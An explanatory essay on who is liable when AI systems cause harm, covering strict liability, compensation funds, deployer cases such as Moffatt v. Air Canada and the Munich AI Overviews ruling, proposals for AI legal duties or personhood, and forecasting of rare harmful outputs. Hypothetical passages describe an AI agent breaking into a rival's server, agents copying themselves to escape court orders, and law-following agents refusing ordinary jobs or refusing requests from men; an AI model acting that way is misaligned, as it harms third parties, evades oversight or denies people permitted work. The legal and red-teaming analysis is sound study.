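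The exclusion of economic loss is a more basic weakness, since many decisions by learning systems cost people money without injuring them. Lawmakers limit such claims partly because one error can cause financial losses to a great many people. A crash that closes a bridge may injure two people and make 10,000 late for work. A bank, meanwhile, could not lend if it had to compensate every applicant it refused. Before anyone can pay the supermarket worker, somebody has to decide that the bank was wrong to refuse her but not others, which requires a standard for good lending decisions. Strict liability is therefore better suited to injuries than to decisions about who gets something.

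A right to payment also helps less if the company can't pay in full. If the robot maker has only $1 million, the pedestrian can recover at most a fifth of her loss. The company's expected cost falls from $500 to $100 per robot, so buying $300 sensors would no longer save it money.

Character Technologies shows that this can happen to a well-known AI company. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attribute the company's trouble partly to high costs and partly to possible liabilities from lawsuits. The winning bid for the app and ongoing business was $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash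 in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and a court hearing is due in December. Anyone with an unpaid claim against a bankrupt company generally has to compete with its other creditors.

Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance. Arnold would also let victims recover the full amount from any responsible company in the supply chain, and would limit contracts that shift a powerful developer's liability to smaller firms.

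### Compensation funds

A fund can pay victims even when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. The Product Liability Directive allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for such victims, preferably without public revenue. New Zealand goes much further. Its public scheme covers most accidental injuries regardless of fault and largely replaces lawsuits over them.

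Hilbert looks to vaccine law, among other fields, for reforms that could fill gaps in AI liability. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays people injured by vaccines whether or not the manufacturer was careless, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents. An equivalent levy on the delivery robots would be $500 per robot, plus administration, because a million robots would cause about 100 accidents costing $500 million in total.

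Careful and careless makers pay the same amount under a flat levy. A company that fitted $300 sensors and eliminated its accidents would still owe $500, whereas under strict liability it would owe nothing. The fund could offer safer makers a discount, but its staff would have to estimate how dangerous each system was, and even the developers may not know that.

The fund would also need rules on whom to pay. The vaccine programme uses a table of recognised injuries, and presumes that the vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time. Doctors can draw up such a table because they know a lot about what vaccines do to the body. An AI fund could not list unforeseen outputs in advance, so it would have to define its cases by the injury, such as a broken leg after a collision with a robot, regardless of what the system had learned to do.

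## The view that the organisation using the system is bound by what it does

Product liability rules don't cover most financial losses, but software can cost people money by telling them something false or agreeing to a deal. The fourth view is that an organisation using a system speaks and acts through it, whether or not anyone there considered the particular output. If the bank's model emails a customer an offer of a loan at 6 per cent, the bank has made that offer.

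The bank chose to let a model deal with applicants, set the permitted decision parameters, and sent the results out under its own name so that people would rely on them. The applicant had no part in this and may not know whether a person or a program wrote the email. *AI and Liability*, an essay on Schneier on Security, compares such software with human staff. A company is liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hires, and it is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name. If using software removed those obligations, companies would have a reason to replace their staff even when the software was no better.

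The comparison with staff supports the view that the organisation is bound, but does not provide a legal basis for it. A model is not a legal person, so vicarious liability does not cover it, at least in England, and an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Courts that rule against deployers can avoid this problem by treating the output as the company's own statement, much as if it had appeared in a printed brochure.

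### A chatbot's advice on air fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days. The airline refused the claim, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

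In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", his own phrase, though people often attribute it to the airline, and he called the argument remarkable. He found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

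But the claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, so it was not enough that the chatbot's words were the airline's own. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers had very little evidence for this, because the airline disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the chatbot may not have been a learning system.

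Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of lawyers, Hedley (2024) calls the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Both descriptions are fair. The ruling does not bind courts, and the airline barely explained its defence. Still, it is hard to see why a customer should lose $650 for believing the airline's own website.

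New York City's MyCity chatbot is a clearer example of an unspecified output. Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that it told business owners they could legally take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had programmed those answers. Three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, compare such low-risk systems to Pomeranians, small dogs whose owners are plainly responsible for them. They think the body behind the chatbot should fix its mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. The city could hardly do more, because a chatbot cannot change the law, and an employer who kept the tips would still owe them to the workers.

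### Google's answer about a publisher

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a German publisher's name and the word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results. It began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. The system had attributed other companies' behaviour to the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publisher to those companies, and the first page cited did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary.

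German courts have usually required a search engine to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because it merely lists other people's pages. On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) refused to extend this protection to Google's AI Overviews. The overview used new wording and, more importantly, contained claims found in none of its sources. The judges therefore treated it as Google's own statement, and added that only Google influenced the algorithms. If the statement were not Google's, the publishers would have nobody suitable to sue, since the owners of the linked sites had never made it.

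Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges replied that people who make a false statement are generally not excused just because a reader could have disproved it. They also thought an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but did not award damages. German law does not require fault for this kind of order, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. The ruling therefore supports a duty to correct false outputs more strongly than a duty to pay damages for them.

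The judges also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anybody's conviction, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The words were still Google's for liability purposes even though nobody at Google believed them, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false report that its editor never read.

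Google also could not easily say that it expected no errors. The essay on Schneier on Security cites tests in which about 10 per cent of overviews contained mistakes, and calculates that 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty overviews every second. That figure is too high, because it assumes that every search produces an overview, but even a hundredth of it would be 160 a second. Google could therefore be sure that some overviews would make false claims about somebody, even if it did not foresee this one about this publisher.

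The law is not settled. The Munich judgment is preliminary, and So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google is set to appeal. Four days after the judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims that a perfume company had brought over AI summaries about imitation scents. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought users would understand such summaries as drawn from other websites, with the search company providing only the technical framework. Both results could stand, because the cases involved different laws and the Munich judges relied heavily on statements invented by the system, but the two courts' views of what a summary is are hard to reconcile.

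Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, is too optimistic in seeing German courts as converging on the Munich court's answer. The paper's list of supporting decisions, from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, leaves out Berlin, and the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. It dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle some of these differences.

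### Hiring software and the word "agent"

An American case raises the question of whether a software company can be the legal agent of its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the screening platform of Workday, a human-resources software company, and got none of them. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

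Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that Mobley could pursue his claim that Workday was such an agent. He had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. The agent would be Workday itself, not its software. Lin added that employers cannot escape liability by delegating this work.

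Her reasoning depends partly on the difference between written rules and learned behaviour. According to Mobley, the software took part in the decisions rather than simply applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". A program that rejected everyone without a driving licence because the employer required one would look much more like an ordinary tool.

Lin also described a vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers without telling them. The employers would lack the intent needed for deliberate discrimination. Unless the vendor could be liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be liable, even though the discrimination was planned.

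One weakness in this use of agency law is that an agent normally works under the control of the person it acts for, but Lin thought it mattered that employers were not alleged to control Workday's tools tightly. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, calls this the formal-control problem and argues that Lin's reasoning already points to a solution, which Chang labels "Functional Control Inversion". A higher court might instead conclude that a company is not its customers' agent if they do not control it.

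The case has gone forward since then, but no court has found that the tools discriminated:

- **July 2024:** Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those of *disparate impact*, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whatever anyone intended.
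- **March 2026:** She again let disparate-impact claims proceed, according to Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026).
- **22 June 2026:** She allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent depended on its customers' liability.
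- **6 July 2026:** Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

These rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove. They suggest that an employer and its software supplier could both be liable for the same rejection, so holding the organisation that uses a system responsible does not necessarily release the developer from liability.

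### Contracts nobody expected

The other party to a contract may have known that something was wrong. In Quoine v. B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, computers made the trades for both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to post orders there. In April 2017, after Quoine changed some passwords, this program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new orders. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best price it could find. B2C2 was a trading firm, and its program had posted orders on the exchange to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each. The customers therefore paid roughly 250 times the market rate, which was about 0.04 bitcoin.

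Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although completed orders were irreversible under its terms. It argued that the trades were void because B2C2 had known, or should have known, that they were a mistake. But B2C2's program could not know anything, and nobody at B2C2 was watching when the program made the trades.

The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written the 10-bitcoin price into the program as a fallback for when it had too little market data. The majority asked whether he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept that price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. They found that he was not, and Quoine lost on the contract claim by four judges to one. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades,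 and believed that such a trader would have recognised a serious error immediately.

The majority's test suits programs like B2C2's, which followed fixed rules. With a learned program, it may be that no programmer chose the price. Suppose B2C2's system had learned by trial and error that absurd prices in a thin market occasionally pay very well. Boonen might never have thought about a price of 10 bitcoin, and B2C2 would then have kept the profit because of his ignorance. Lord Mance's test works better here because it does not depend on what the programmer thought months earlier.

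The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, takes a different approach. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other side may not rely on an unexpected action, however, if both of these conditions hold in the light of all the circumstances:

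1. The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose a shop's pricing agent, which learns from past sales, offers a $1,000 camera for $1 and a customer buys it. The sale counts as the shop's act, but whether the customer can insist on it depends on the circumstances.

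| Circumstances | Could the shop reasonably have expected the price? | Should the buyer have known that the shop did not? | May the buyer rely on the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar cameras cost $1,000 everywhere else, and nothing suggests a promotion | No | Yes | No |
| The shop often advertises $1 deals to attract new customers | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably |
| The agent sold two other cameras for $1 last week, and the shop knew but left it running | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
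| The price is $850, not $1 | Probably | No | Yes |

In the third row, the shop loses the protection of this rule even if the buyer suspected an error, though the general law of mistake might still help it. This seems right, because the shop had a warning and could have set a minimum price of, say, $600. The case is harder if the shop had no warning but also set no minimum. It could not have expected a $1 camera in particular, but it could perhaps have expected a badly wrong price eventually. The outcome depends on how broadly the court describes the "action", as it does with defects under the EU's product rules.

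Under the first row, the shop is in about the same position as if a person had typed the wrong price. In 2005, Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to enforce online orders for 1,606 laser printers at S$66 each instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew about the mistake. Courts can therefore hold a deployer to its system's contracts in general and still refuse to enforce some of them.

The party using the system may also be an individual. If someone tells a shopping agent to buy a kettle and it buys 40, the Model Law would normally attribute the order to that person. The seller may have had no reason to suspect a mistake, since some buyers, such as hotels, order kettles in bulk. The essay on Schneier on Security mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for purchases its customers do not want. The case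 for binding the party using the system is weaker when that party is a consumer, who has less control over the system than the company that supplied it.

### Deployers with little control

Many businesses are in a similar position. A small travel agency that rents a chatbot did not train it and usually cannot inspect it, and the developer may update it overnight. It seems harsh to hold the agency responsible for behaviour it could neither see nor change. The Munich ruling does little to answer this objection, because Google built the system it used, and the judges relied partly on Google's influence over the algorithms. Vetrugno would extend the ruling's principle to every business that uses generative AI to communicate with the public, including those, like the travel agency, that have no such influence.

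The agency does control whether it uses a chatbot, and it can stop the chatbot from quoting refunds or have an employee confirm them. As Himmelreich argues about the officer and the drone, someone can control whether a system operates without controlling each thing it does. A better reply is that the customer has even less control than the agency. The agency can compare suppliers, test the chatbot and refuse to use it, while the customer has only the answer on the screen. If one of them has to bear the loss from a wrong answer, it should normally be the agency, even if it did nothing blameworthy. This reasoning goes further than Moffatt, where the airline lost because it had been careless.

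The agency can then try to recover the cost from the developer through an *indemnity*, a contractual promise by one party to cover another's losses. Suppose the agency has to honour refunds of $650 each that the chatbot offered to 2,000 customers, at a total cost of $1.3 million. If the developer has promised to cover such losses in full, it pays the $1.3 million. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $50,000, the agency has to pay the remaining $1.25 million itself. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher limit, but a small agency will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

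An indemnity does not affect the customers' rights. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators". The agency therefore has to pay its customers first, and bears the loss if the developer is insolvent. It may also have to show that the error came from the trained model rather than from its own instructions to the chatbot, even though the developer holds most of the evidence.

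## The view that AI systems should bear legal duties themselves

A travel agency and its supplier may argue over who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer, but no court will hold the chatbot itself liable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system cannot itself be liable. Two American states have gone further and passed laws against granting personhood to AI, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024.

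Some lawyers and AI researchers want to give AI systems legal status. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, the Law Commission called legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option and listed filling liability gaps among the reasons for it. It also thought current systems "may not be sufficiently advanced to warrant this reform option", according to Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025).

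People often confuse three different proposals:

| | Full legal personality | Limited status | Duties without rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system would have | Property, contracts and the right to sue, as well as duties | A registered identity, with money or insurance set aside for claims | Legal duties only |
| Main purpose | To let AI systems do business in their own name | To give victims something to pursue when they cannot find an owner | To make it possible for an AI system to break the law |
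| Who pays the victim | The system, from its own property | The fund or insurer, and perhaps an owner | The people or companies behind the system |

### A wrong that nobody committed

Suppose a hotel chain asks an employee to find out what a rival charges for conference rooms. The employee guesses a password to the rival's server and copies its price list, and the rival spends $40,000 repairing its security. The employee has committed a *tort*, a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. The chain will probably be vicariously liable, however carefully it chose and trained the employee. Now suppose the chain gives the same instruction to an AI agent, which does the same thing.

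O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains why the second case is harder for the rival:

1. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort.
2. Committing a tort means breaching a legal duty.
3. The law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person.
4. So the agent had no duty to breach and committed no tort.
5. So the chain has nothing to be vicariously liable for.

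O'Keefe, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, would change step 3 by giving AI agents legal duties. The break-in would then be a tort, and the chain would answer for it as it would for an employee's. (Some torts also require intent, and whether an agent can have it is a separate dispute.)

The rival has few other ways to get its money. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that victims still have remedies in areas such as contract, negligence and product liability. But the rival has no contract with the chain, a negligence claim will fail if the chain took reasonable care, and product liability law generally does not cover a company's financial losses. The rival would have a better chance if an employee of the chain had watched the break-in and let it continue, because the chain could then be vicariously liable for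 that employee, as Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* suggests. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, expect a gap in liability to open as AI systems replace employees.

O'Keefe has found a real gap, but giving agents duties would not close it everywhere. On the Taskforce's reading of English law, vicarious liability requires another legal *person* to be liable, and O'Keefe does not propose to make the agent a person. Parliament would have to change that rule as well, and in doing so it could skip the agent's duties and make the chain liable for anything that would have been a tort if an employee had done it. Lim and Morgan propose statutory vicarious liability for commercial uses of AI.

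O'Keefe uses the term "fictive approach" for asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. He accepts that courts could use this approach for vicarious liability, but thinks it will become strained because agents can copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase their own memories. Suppose a website allows each visitor three attempts at a password, and 500 copies of an agent make one attempt each. A judge could compare this to one person guessing 500 times or to 500 people guessing once each. A law written for AI agents could settle the matter, but so could a law written for the companies that use them. The example therefore supports new rules more than it supports a new kind of duty-holder.

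In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) deny that there is an accountability gap. They describe AI systems as "non-personal agents" and argue that existing doctrines, including an employer's vicarious liability, already attribute these systems' actions to identifiable people and companies. If American courts agree, they could hold those people and companies responsible without new legislation. The Taskforce's statement suggests the opposite for England, at least on vicarious liability.

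### Agents that refuse illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes vicarious liability as only one part of a larger plan. Developers would design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to, particularly in government and other high-stakes work. Such an agent would be a "legal actor", meaning that the law would treat its actions as its own and impose duties on it without having to give it any rights.

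Some proponents argue that rights and duties can exist separately. A person in a coma has rights but no practical duties, so something else could have duties but no rights. They mention slavery as the historical example but reject it as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, offers a better comparison in Spain's "entities without legal personality". Spanish tax law, for instance, can treat an inheritance that no heir has accepted as a taxpayer. This suggests that the idea is legally workable, although an inheritance has money to pay its tax and an AI agent may have none.

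An obvious objection is that AI systems are tools, and after a stabbing we blame the person, not the knife. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. That may be so, but the requirement would have an effect only if it bound the people who make and sell knives.

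They largely accept this point, because their plan puts duties on people too. A developer might have to take reasonable care to ensure that an agent follows the law, a deployer might be strictly liable if the agent breaks it, and a user might be liable for knowingly using a lawless agent. For some government work, they would require agents to pass a test before deployment, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits afterwards. They are less sure what to require of private companies in advance. The agent's own duties would mainly provide a standard for judging developers, deployers and users.

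Lack of legal knowledge is probably not the main obstacle to AI systems meeting legal duties. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no better than a B on law-school exams in 2022, while its o3 model got several A+ grades in 2025. Getting an agent to act on what it knows is harder, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

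An agent might also follow the law too strictly. The workshop's participants discussed how people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic rules. A delivery company would have little use for an agent that refused every job on which the driver might have to double-park. Another risk is that an agent learns from its training data that men commit more violent crime, and refuses requests from men that it would accept from women. Such refusals would be an unspecified output of the training that was supposed to keep the agent lawful.

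Some participants doubted that duties could work without any rights. To decide fairly whether an agent broke the law, a court might have to let somebody defend it or appeal on its behalf. The *Proceedings* accept this, but suggest that an agent could still have far fewer rights than most legal persons. In the hotel case, the chain would have a strong reason to pay for the defence, since it would owe the $40,000 if the agent lost.

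### Something for victims to pursue

Vicarious liability does not help a victim when there is nobody to hold liable for what an AI system did. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it causes harm, and the victim cannot find anyone to sue.

Leibo and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. They think it unhelpful to ask whether an AI system is "really" a person. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, because the owners may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. The law could similarly let people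 sue an ownerless AI agent and seize its money without giving the agent a vote or a right to welfare.

The comparison with ships is a good one up to a point. A ship is valuable, and once it is under arrest it stays in the harbour. An agent can make a copy of itself and continue elsewhere, leaving the court with some software that nobody wants to buy. Leibo and colleagues compare this with a "phoenix company", which people set up to escape the debts of an old one, and they suggest several safeguards:

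- An agent would need a registration certificate to do business, and an authority could revoke it.
- Agents could need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do.
- Permanent records would show which agent created which, so that a banned agent could not easily come back as a copy.
- Companies that supply the underlying models would check the certificates and refuse to serve banned agents.

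These measures would work best on agents whose owners cooperate, and those owners can usually be sued. An agent running on a downloaded model could avoid the suppliers' checks, although it would still have to pay for computing and might struggle to find a bank.

Requiring every agent to have an identifiable owner would be simpler than giving agents legal duties. Leibo and colleagues think this is not enough, partly because owners may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. That is a weak reason to create a new legal status, since lawmakers can restrict such defences directly, as California has begun to do. Their better reason is that owners die and some hide. Even then, the victim mostly needs money, which an insurer or a public fund can provide without anyone suing the agent. Many countries already have funds that pay people injured by untraceable drivers. The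 stronger case for limited status is that it would let a court name the agent in an order to shut it down.

### Empty accounts and shields

Full legal personality has been the most discussed proposal, but it has had the least success. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed this, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

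*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more recent version, the "A-corp", which is a kind of company that people create and own but AI systems run. An AI agent may consist of several models, many copies and a changing set of helpers, which makes it hard to say who or what signed a contract. The A-corp would give the collection one legal identity and link it to its human owners.

Some critics of legal personality for machines share Sparrow's view that nobody can really punish a machine. This is an objection to full personality if the aim is to put the machine on trial as a wrongdoer. It does not apply to limited status, because a court can empty a fund or revoke a certificate even if the loss does not matter to the agent, or to law-following AI, which relies on design instead of punishment. Leibo and colleagues cite an argument by Salib and Goldstein that an AI system with property would have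 something to lose and could therefore be deterred. That may be true of some systems, but only if training has made their choices depend on keeping their money.

Only full legal personality would give AI systems broad rights to use against people. An AI system with property could sue its customers or resist their claims, and lawmakers would have to decide whose interests came first. The other two proposals mostly avoid this problem, since a registered agent or a legal actor would need few rights outside court.

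The objections about money are harder to answer, and they also apply to limited legal status. A victim may win a case against an AI system that has no money, and the people who profited from the system may owe nothing. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, through which governments tried to support the price of tin. The Council ran out of money in 1985. It was a legal person separate from its members, and the House of Lords refused to make the governments pay its creditors.

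The usual safeguard is to require assets to cover damage, but how well this works depends heavily on the details. Suppose an agent earns its owner $50,000 a year and has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing $4 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 a year, so the agent does more harm than good unless other people benefit from it. Suppose also that the law requires the owner to put $100,000 into a fund for victims or buy insurance.

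| Rule | What victims receive after an accident | Owner's average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| The fund pays, and the owner owes nothing more | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| The fund pays, and the owner owes the rest | $4 million, if the owner has it | $200,000 |
| The owner must insure the full amount | $4 million | About $200,000, plus the insurer's costs |

Under the first rule, the owner gains an average of $45,000 a year, while victims bear an average of $195,000 in uncompensated losses. This is the shield that the critics fear. Leibo and colleagues model the fund on the Roman *peculium*, money that a slave owner let a slave use in business. The *peculium* had the same flaw, because it limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. A mandatory fund therefore answers the objection only if it is large enough to cover the likely damage or the owner remains liable for the rest.

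The A-corp could have the same problem. If its owners had the limited liability that shareholders normally have, victims would know whom the agent was working for but could not reach that person's money. Courts can make a company's owners pay, but they rarely do.

Giving AI agents duties without rights would not shield anyone financially, because the agents would have no property and could not take over anyone's debts. A milder form of the objection still applies. Several workshop participants worried that talk of AI systems breaking the law would draw attention away from the developers. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that developers and users would have duties of their own. This is a good answer if lawmakers enact both sets of duties. If they gave duties only to the agents, a company could admit that its agent had broken the law without compensating the victim.

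## Whether makers can foresee outputs they did not specify

A developer who could not have expected a harm has a good defence against blame and negligence claims, but a much weaker one against strict liability. Foreseeability still partly matters under strict liability because of the EU's state-of-the-art defence. If makers can usually foresee the harm their systems do, Matthias's responsibility gap is small and negligence covers most careless releases. Otherwise, many victims will get no money without strict liability.

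### The output, its category and its rate

At the imaginary bank, someone might have foreseen the exact refusal, that kind of mistake, or how often such mistakes would happen.

| What someone foresees | Example at the bank | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The exact output | The model will refuse this supermarket worker because her wages arrive daily | Matthias's argument, which excuses makers who cannot predict it |
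| The category | The model will wrongly refuse some people whose pay follows an unusual pattern | Foreseeability in negligence |
| The rate | The model will wrongly refuse about 1 applicant in 2,000 for this reason | Deciding which precautions are worth their cost |

Someone can foresee the kind of event that may occur, its frequency, or the specific instances without foreseeing all three. A fire insurer knows roughly how many houses in a city will burn next year but not which ones. A developer can list "deletes the user's files" as a danger without knowing whether it will happen once a year or once an hour.

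Nobody can foresee every exact output of a learning system, and negligence law does not require it. The legal questions are whether the category of output was foreseeable and, if so, whether the developer took reasonable precautions, which depends partly on how often such outputs occur. The disagreement is therefore about which categories developers can foresee and at what rates.

### From one in a million to 20,000 a week

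Suppose each use of a system has the same small probability p of a certain failure, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system has probability p of failing on each use, the average number of failures in n uses is np. When p is one in a million and people use the system a million times, that average is 1, and the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) puts this chance at approximately np, which is accurate only when np is small.

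Hilbert cites a figure of over 20 billion ChatGPT messages a week. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 20,000 times a week, and the chance of a week without one is practically zero. But failures are not independent. One faulty update can cause thousands in an afternoon, so the weekly count may vary a lot around its average.

A failure that is a remote possibility for one deployer can be nearly certain for the developer. A bank that uses the model for 100,000 applications a year has about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure in that time. The bank's staff might reasonably never have thought of it, but the developer has much less excuse because its model serves thousands of such customers.

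High message volume also limits what a test with no failures can show. If a million test messages produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about 5 per cent of the time. That rate would mean 60,000 failures a week at ChatGPT's volume.

Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 630,000 of 900 million users. OpenAI therefore cannot treat a conversation with someone in crisis as unlikely, although the estimate does not measure the model's mistakes.

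### Estimating rates before release

Most safety tests put each question to a model only once or a few times, so they miss many harmful answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once. When they asked each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

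Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not happened yet. For each test question, they measure the probability p that the model will give a particular harmful answer. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Then they fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rarity among the questions, and extend the line to a much larger number of questions.

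In an invented example, the riskiest question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a factor of 1.5. A straight line means that each further tenfold increase in questions divides −ln p by 1.5 again.

| | −ln p | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest question in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
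| Riskiest in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Riskiest in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| Riskiest in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Using the forecast, a developer would expect there to be a question that produces a harmful answer once in every 60 attempts. A developer who had only the first two rows might think the model is safe.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested forecasts of how Claude models respond to requests for dangerous information. They used between 100 and 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any one question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, while a simpler statistical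 method's forecast was too low in 72 per cent.

An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to show that a risk exists, but often not enough to decide whether a company should have paid for a particular precaution. The tests also drew their small and large question sets from the same source. There are far more than 90,000 real users, and their questions do not all come from the developer's source.

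Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that if one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in real use will contain about a hundred. A forecast based on that test then describes only the ordinary prompts. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecasts underestimated how likely each of the eleven models they tested was to begin its reply with an offensive word. A better forecasting formula cannot fix this if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

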